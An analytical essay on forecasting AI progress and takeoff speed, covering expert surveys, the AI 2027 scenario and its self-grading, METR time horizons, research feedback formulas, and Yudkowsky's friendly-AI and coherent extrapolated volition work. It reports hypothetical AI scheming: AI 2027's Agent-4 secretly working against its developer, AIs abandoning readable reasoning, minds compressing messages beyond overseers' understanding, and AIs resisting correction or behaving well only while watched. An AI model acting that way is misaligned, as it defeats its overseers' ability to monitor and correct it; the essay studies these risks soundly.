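In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. The public may be underestimating it even more. Portfolio reports that in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts, who expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

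These panels also address the lack of feedback. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the institute asks for specific numerical forecasts and then measures their accuracy. Experts can adjust when they learn within a year or two that they were wrong, which they couldn't do if they had forecast only a single date decades ahead.

### Whether old failures count against short dates

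Failed forecasts like Simon's for 1985 don't show that people who forecast AI are usually too optimistic, though they are often cited as a reason to dismiss any date in the near future. Armstrong and Sotala's data include 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012. Human-level AI didn't exist then, so every predicted date that had passed was too early. A prediction that is forty years too late can't be proved wrong until AI arrives.

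They do show that experts can be confident of an early date on weak evidence. Simon was extrapolating from programs that could prove simple theorems and play board games. Anyone who names 2030 today has much better evidence, including systems that write software and reportedly solve famous problems in mathematics. His failure is a reason to examine that evidence carefully, but we can't infer from it whether the evidence is good enough.

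Simon's example is more relevant to forecasts that cover every kind of work than to narrower ones. The recent surprises have mostly been in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an answer and developers can train AI on large numbers of problems. Simon saw machines succeed at a few intellectual tasks and concluded that they would soon manage all the others. Expecting AI to run a hospital or a building site by 2030 because it can prove theorems relies on much the same inference.

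Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty about any predicted date for AI. People tend to apply this advice only to dates they find too early. If nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecast of 2098 is as doubtful as one of 2028, and nobody can rule out 2030.

Another reason for suspicion is that the 18-year wait in AI Impacts' latest survey resembles many of the old predictions, about a third of which gave a wait of 16 to 25 years. A sceptic could say that researchers have merely settled on the traditional twenty years. The trend so far is against this, because the wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years, whereas a habitual forecast of twenty years would stay the same. The sceptic will have a much better case if a survey in 2030 still gives a wait of about 18 years.

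## AI 2027 and how long the transition would last

Surveys mostly cover when AI will match people, and provide much less information about what follows. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that later period month by month, in a scenario that begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text as a story. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

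### The milestones and the research multiplier

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. OpenBrain reaches four milestones in 2027.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every intellectual task in AI research | August |
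| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December |

The transition from AI that can do all of the research to superintelligence therefore takes four months, or nine counting from the superhuman coder. AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long people alone would need to make the same progress in software, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about a month if AI makes research 50 times faster.

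AI 2027 calls this speed-up the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5, its figure for early 2026, means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which AI 2027 says account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

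In *AI 2027*, the multiplier on algorithmic progress is 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each value held until the next, the first nine months of 2027 would contain 113 months of algorithmic progress, or more than nine years. *AI 2027* says the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the same events might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

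### Where the story splits

By September, OpenBrain depends on an AI called Agent-4, which has goals of its own and is secretly working against the company. Researchers find signs of this but no proof. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

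In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on a Guardian report, says that the AIs kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, people stay in control. The authors wrote that ending second, by asking what would most plausibly lead to people staying in control from the same starting point. They warn that it isn't their recommended plan.

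The speed of the transition makes the committee's choice much harder. With a multiplier of 50, two months of research at full speed produce more than eight years of normal algorithmic progress, so OpenBrain would lose a great deal of progress in a short pause. Even Agent-4's weaker predecessor does work in a day that people need several days to check. AI 2027 also assumes that the AIs stop reasoning in readable English. If they kept using it, people could notice bad goals much more easily, and AI 2027 says its story would be more optimistic.

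### What METR's time horizons measure

The predicted date of the superhuman coder rests partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to how often the model succeeds at each length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, and the model may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

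AI 2027 cites a METR report in which the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It says that if the trend keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years.

That forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the trend will speed up. In spring 2025 the best model's 80 per cent horizon was about 15 minutes. Doubling every four months for two years would raise it to 16 hours, or two working days. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the same two years, it would have to double 13 times, or about once every eight weeks. One argument for a speed-up is that a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't, so later doublings should be easier. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10 per cent less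 time than the last, 13 doublings take 30 months instead of 52.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, shorter than the four months the forecast had used. But METR has too few long tasks to follow the trend much further. By May 2026 it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, while the forecast depends on tasks that take months.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a program has to be able to score the result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. He also reports that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart or following the path in *AI 2027* would imply.

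Naam's second finding, that horizons double more slowly in real work, matters more. If horizons were a tenth as long in real work but doubled at the same rate, the forecast would slip by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months each. If they also double more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term growth rate, but evidence of this kind could show that the scenario's path is wrong.

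### How the scenario has scored so far

The authors have checked their own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the non-profit behind the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
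| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American AI companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score started at 72 per cent and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph published with the scenario, but the authors had drawn that graph incorrectly. It grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

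The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75 per cent, but the authors averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate. That is reasonable because they were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power.

They then extended the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from January to December 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. The slower pace therefore delays the takeoff and lengthens it from one year to about two.

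In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise may be because they stopped scoring some old predictions, including the one for the mid-2025 coding score, which had gone badly. They acknowledged two clear misses. The scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this. A survey also showed no increase in how important the public considers AI.

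### How the authors' dates have moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they did not give even odds that the event would happen by then. Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60 per cent chance that the event will come later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication their medians were later, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

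Their dates moved later during 2025. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Marcus took this as vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that events were far more likely to go some other way. That is true of any story with so many details, as the authors admit, but it doesn't show whether the pace is roughly right, which the grading can test.

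After that postponement, Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. The date is for an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

By August the authors trusted time horizons less, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

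doublings needed = log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2

time needed = 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, or until about May 2028.

The date depends more on the starting uplift than on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But a METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, which gives a date of about May 2027 with a doubling time of three and a half months. People are poor judges of their own uplift, though. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, but the programmers thought they were faster.

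Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had independently chosen the inputs for each method.

In November the project moved its dates earlier again, after METR published a report on AI progress inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move earlier in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but unlike the project, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent. In lectures the same month, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that AI would probably improve much faster within a year or two (published as Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful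 thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, although the group wants slower progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### A formula for the length of the transition

*AI 2027* bases its four months on a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that runs AI. Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Software quality here means how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

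Each doubling of quality then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, the research also goes twice as fast after each doubling. Therefore

time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 6 months and r = 1.5, the doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. If r = 0.7, they take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months and keep getting longer, so there is no explosion. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 6 months. In Solomonoff's calculation, each doubling needs the same two years of thought, which is equivalent to an infinite r.

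Software cannot improve without limit, so the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, is more informative than the time for infinitely many.

| r | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Unlimited |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Unlimited |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 months | 29 months |
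| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months | 15 months |

All of these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, ten doublings at r = 1.5 would take a little over four months, about the length of the transition in *AI 2027*. A short transition therefore requires both a high r and AI that has already sped up research a great deal by the time it takes over.

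### Published estimates of r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for other kinds, though those had wide margins of error. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, uses a middle value of 1.2 for AI and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

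That range is too wide to give a useful date. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 15 months at the top of the range and almost 9,000 years at the bottom. Davidson and Houlden also varied how much AI would speed up research at first and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

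Measuring r is hard because AI companies increased their staff and their computing power at the same time. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on more chips, an estimate that attributes all of it to researchers will be too high. The researchers' skill may also have changed, and nobody has a good measure of that.

Ideas can get harder to find, as critics of fast takeoffs often point out, and research can still yield enough of a return for an explosion. The value of r already accounts for this difficulty, since it measures how much extra research each doubling needs. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or about 4.2 doublings of research effort over four decades. The number of components on a chip doubled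 about 21 times in the same period, which gives an r of about 5.

The objection is stronger against the assumption that r stays constant. As software approaches the best performance its hardware allows, each improvement should become harder and r should fall below 1. *AI 2027* gives an example in which AI speeds up research 100 times, so a cost that used to halve every year halves every 3.65 days. If only five to ten halvings are possible, progress levels off after 18 to 37 days. The explosion would be very fast but might end with AI still far from superintelligence.

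### Why computing power could slow the loop

The formula assumes that twice as much thinking produces twice as much research. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. Suppose doubling the AI's thinking speeds up research only by a factor of 2^a, where a is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so an explosion requires a to be greater than 1/r.

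With r = 1.5, a has to be above 0.67 for each doubling to be shorter than the last. If a is only 0.5, the doublings take 6, 6.7 and 7.6 months, and the 29-month explosion doesn't happen. A moderate shortage of computing power can therefore matter as much as a large change in r.

*AI 2027* includes this kind of limit. In the scenario, the coding AIs of March 2027 do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders running at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million coders, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. By September, 300,000 copies of a better AI think about 50 times faster than people, and algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. Adjusted for speed, the workforce has grown about tenfold, but the speedup in progress has grown more than that because the new AI is also better at choosing experiments.

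This skill, which AI researchers call research taste, could relieve the shortage, since a good researcher wastes fewer experiments. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes a test of it by P-Zero Research that used eight tasks from real AI development and 24 human experts. The best model beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, and the score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. But the test covers only designing experiments and interpreting results. It leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which a company with limited computing power would also need to do well.

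Better software can also let a company do more with its existing chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, the company can run twice as many experiments of that size. This helps less if the important experiments have to be as large as the latest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. When they counted all research computing alike, they found that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They no longer found this when they allowed for the growing size of the latest models. The data don't yet show which approach is right, so both a fast transition and a slow one remain possible.

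### Thinkism and experiments that take real time

Kevin Kelly, who also named the Maes–Garreau law, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind, however clever, could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and these take time because a smarter scientist can't make cells grow faster.

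Kelly's argument holds for ageing, where it would take years to show that even a successful drug works. It is weaker for the transition, because most AI research takes place on computers and its experiments can run faster as the software improves.

AI research still involves waiting, because a company can't benefit from most new training methods until it has trained a model with them, and a large training run can take months. Suppose no doubling could take less than three months. At r = 1.5, the first four doublings would be unaffected, but the next six would take three months each, so ten doublings would take about 36 months instead of 26. Infinitely many doublings could also no longer happen in a finite time.

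Lifland and colleagues left retraining out of their model until August 2026. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third author, worried that they might have missed other delays of the same kind. So in a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months for AI to go from automating coding to matching the top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

AI companies can shorten the wait by accepting shorter training runs or by improving an existing model instead of starting again. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes the second approach and replaces giant new training runs with almost continuous further training. This should help for a while, but some improvements may require a new design that needs a full training run.

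A shortage of chips might not last, because AI could help to design chips, build factories and run the economy that pays for them. The main model leaves this out, so it may overestimate how long a slow transition would take. Halstead corrected for this by capping some of his simulations at two, five or ten years. An r below 1 would rule out an explosion from software alone, but AI might still improve faster and faster over a decade as the supply of chips grew.

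### What an explosion would look like from inside

The length of a transition also depends on whose time you measure. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of minds living inside a computer that keeps getting faster. People outside would see the minds think and act faster and faster. The minds would notice no change in their own lives, because everything inside the computer would speed up equally, but they would see the outside world slow down.

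Suppose r = 1.5 and all the improvement goes into running the AI researchers faster. Under the formula, people outside see successive doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. The researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so they experience the same four steps as taking 6, 9.5, 15 and 24 months. People outside would call this an intelligence explosion, while to the researchers, ideas would seem to be getting harder to find.

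Hutter also distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, much as Bostrom distinguished weak superintelligence from strong. Outsiders might struggle to tell which was happening. The minds would probably compress their messages to save time, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Outsiders could still measure electricity use, or check finished proofs and programs, but they might learn little about what the minds were planning.

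*AI 2027* puts four months between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, and a committee has to decide within that time whether to trust Agent-4. The same period would feel like almost 17 years to an AI thinking 50 times faster than a person.

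## The plan to build a friendly superintelligence first

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, worked for about two decades to learn how to give a self-improving AI goals that are good for people. They wanted to build such an AI before anyone else built one carelessly. Their plan was the fullest early attempt to meet I. J. Good's condition that an ultraintelligent machine be docile.

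### From a target of 2005 to "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky started out wanting the Singularity as soon as possible. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he described a "huge philosophical blunder" he had made at sixteen. He had thought he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and let it go, because if right and wrong existed, a superintelligence would presumably discover them.

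Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a deadline of 2010 for the Singularity and preferred 2005. He guessed that AI would arrive in 2020 at the current rate of progress. But he gave an even chance that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he expected the weapons it made possible to destroy the world. He concluded that AI had to arrive at least ten years sooner, and that people could not be "picky" about the kind of Singularity they got. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade regulation of AI.

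The plan includes a rule for choosing between actions, in which you multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. In his example, one action leads to a nanotechnology war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Another leads to them with probabilities of 20 and 45 per cent. If the Singularity is worth 1 and the war −1, then

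value of the first action = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

value of the second action = 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25,

so the second is better. The rule is sensible, but the example treats every Singularity as equally good and has no entry for a superintelligence that kills everyone.

A year later he was even more optimistic. In the mailing-list post *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) said he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them to do in one step what a fast processor could do in many.

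He had previously expected computers to match the brain in 2025. A reduction of three or four orders of magnitude is 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 18 months per doubling, which moves the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where the evidence was. He replied that he was responsible for making his best guess, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. In another message in the thread, apparently also his, the writer allowed for dates up to 2020 but called 2025 ridiculously late.

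By June 2001 Yudkowsky had published a book-length work on making AI safe, but he still didn't really believe the project could fail. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how this changed in late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and he saw that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't make the risk smaller. He decided to stop planning to write the AI and to admit that he didn't yet know how.

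### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that acts to benefit people and not to harm them, from the time it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world, however intelligent it later becomes. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. To be cautious, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so its goals would be the only protection.

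A sceptic might say that an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would turn the solar system into a computer and kill everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears this story knows at once that the AI has done something unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make that judgement could avoid the mistake. He hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

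### Coherent extrapolated volition and Fred's diamond

By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that the AI should try to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want with more knowledge and better thinking. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would work out these wishes from detailed models of people's minds.

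His simplest example involves a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the AI knows that the diamond is in box B. It could work out what Fred wants as follows:

1. Fred's decision is box A.
2. He chose it only because he wants the diamond and thinks it is there.
3. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would choose box B.
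4. Fred's extrapolated volition is therefore box B.

Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him. The real Fred would readily agree with this once he saw inside the boxes.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so his extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder. This result is easy to accept, but the AI has overruled Fred by predicting how his character would develop, which is much less certain than the location of a diamond.

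Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. His method for combining many people's wishes counted strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

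He gave no formula, but the simplest one would multiply the three quantities. With invented scores for strength and clarity, the majority gets 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 and the minority gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it, and to shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. Two days after writing these rules for weighing wishes, he decided they might not belong in the first version, because humanity's extrapolated volition should be free to choose its own. That volition could also replace the whole procedure or decide against having such an AI.

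The plan needs a careful group to build superintelligence before anyone else does. The group must be able to specify what people value, or at least a procedure for finding out. The AI must keep its goals while it improves itself, and the group must have enough time to do all of this.

### Whether a careful group would get there first

Yudkowsky thought that careless builders had the easier job. They could try methods at random and combine whatever worked without understanding why. Faster computers would keep making this easier, but they wouldn't help anyone choose the right goals. The careful group therefore has to do more work than its rivals and still finish first, under the competitive pressure that Vinge thought would defeat any safety rules.

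In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to win. He also thought the group would miss important things if it worked without a concrete AI design. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. That is a good reason for the careful group not to rush, but it doesn't refute Legg's main point, because a careless group can still finish first.

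The economist Robin Hanson doubted that being first would matter so much. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster without giving any small group control of the world. He thought most progress came from many small improvements, which people copy and trade. He expected that in a world with many AIs of similar ability, laws and markets would do more to keep the peace than any one machine's goals.

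Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is different from other products. He argued that fairly small changes to the brain gave humans abilities that chimpanzees can't get by trading with us, and that an AI that rewrites itself wouldn't have to share its improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down how much extra ability it expects from further investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the answers. The estimates of r used in forecasts of the transition are an attempt to do this.

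Whether a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a careful group is two months ahead. If AI's abilities double once a year, the group's AI is only about 12 per cent better than its nearest rival. If they double every month, it is four times better, and if they double every week, it is about 400 times better. So the plan needs a very short transition or a much longer lead.

So far the evidence mostly supports Hanson. Several companies have built similar systems from published research, purchased chips and enormous amounts of text, and AI 2027 puts the leading American company's advantage at no more than two months in 2025. Yudkowsky was right that one general system could learn many different tasks, but no company has yet used one to leave the others behind. MIRI never came close to building such a system.

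### Whether anyone can specify human values

Yudkowsky agreed with critics who say that nobody can write down a complete list of human values. He thought human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. If programmers gave an AI only the ten most important ones, it would ignore the others, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Extrapolated volition doesn't need such a list because the AI gets its values from people's minds.

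The procedure works best when people disagree about facts. *Creating Friendly AI* imagines a planet whose political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so the quarrel would end if they knew which side was safer. But if one party thought fast driving was worth some deaths, more knowledge might not bring them any closer, and the AI might have no coherent volition to act on.

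Someone also has to decide how the extrapolation works, including how much faster the imagined Fred thinks and which people he grows up with. Yudkowsky wanted humanity to correct any mistakes by rewriting the procedure. But he admitted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final versions of the procedure, each of which would, by its own standards, need no further change. In that case the programmers' choices could permanently affect the future, although he had designed the proposal to give them no more say than anyone else.

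In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an alternative called coherent aggregated volition. It would look for a consistent set of goals close to the ones people already have, without predicting how people would change. This involves less guesswork, but it would preserve more of today's mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate moral growth because people in the past accepted slavery, and people in the future might be as horrified by something we consider normal as we are by slavery.

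### Whether goals survive self-improvement

In 2004 Yudkowsky called keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself "relatively straightforward" in theory. An AI that wants to protect people has a good reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't, since the new AI would protect fewer of them. But an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to keep its own. Yudkowsky therefore wanted goals that people could still correct after every rewrite. This is harder because the AI's existing goals give it a motive to resist correction.

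An AI that tries to keep its goals may be unable to check that it has kept them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described one obstacle in 2013. Suppose an AI replaces itself only with a successor whose reasoning it can prove to be sound. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent mathematical system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The AI could therefore fully trust only a successor that reasons with a weaker system than its own, and each later successor would need a weaker system still. Edge's short profile, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, still lists stable preferences in self-rewriting AI among his main research problems.

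Small errors would also build up. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survived 100 rewrites would be

0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent.

A 90 per cent chance of success over 100 rewrites would require each one to be about 99.9 per cent reliable, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, from 2010, he disputed the institute's claim that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone unless its designers had proved it safe. The institute argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel replied that people don't pick minds at random, and that an AI they design and teach would probably share some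 of their values. He doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe, and he thought researchers would learn more from building early systems and studying them.

He was right that early systems would be informative, and nearly everything researchers know about AI's goals today comes from experiments on real models. But an AI might behave well while people can still correct it and differently once they can't. Experiments on weak systems can reduce this uncertainty, though in the case that matters most, a mistake may be permanent.

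### Bostrom's advice on the order of inventions

Yudkowsky had set his first deadline by asking which technology would arrive first. In 2002, Nick Bostrom turned that question into a general policy, which he called differential technological development. The policy is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protection is ready when the danger arrives. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology for good, and it can help even if every invention is inevitable.

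Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to superintelligence and nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence too. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could deal with nanotechnology for us. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent from nanotechnology and 30 per cent from superintelligence. Then

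total risk with superintelligence first = 30 per cent

total risk with nanotechnology first = 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 per cent.

Waiting becomes slightly better if the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence from 30 to 10 per cent, because the total risk with nanotechnology first then falls to 28 per cent. It is better whenever the extra years bring the risk from superintelligence below 12.5 per cent. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how dangerous the rival technology is and how much safer the extra time would make superintelligence. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline has passed and such weapons still don't exist in 2026, so there was much more time than he thought.

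It is also hard to speed up only the protective technology. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. The method made language models better behaved, but it also turned them into products that people wanted to buy, which brought more money and competitors into the field. A supporter of Bostrom's policy could reply that some safety work, such as methods for detecting deception, has less commercial value. But nobody can be sure in advance which discoveries will help only with safety.

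### Why MIRI now asks for a halt

MIRI gave up the plan in stages. In December 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put most of its effort into policy and public communication. Its leaders still think a friendly superintelligence is possible in principle, but they no longer expect anyone to work out how to make one before companies build an unfriendly one.

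In March 2023 Yudkowsky asked in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He said the participating countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He and MIRI's Nate Soares made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). This is almost a complete reversal of his position in 2000, when he was ready to move an AI project abroad to escape regulation. His opinion of how powerful superintelligence would be has hardly changed, but he now thinks almost every superintelligence people could build would be a disaster, so it matters much less who builds it.

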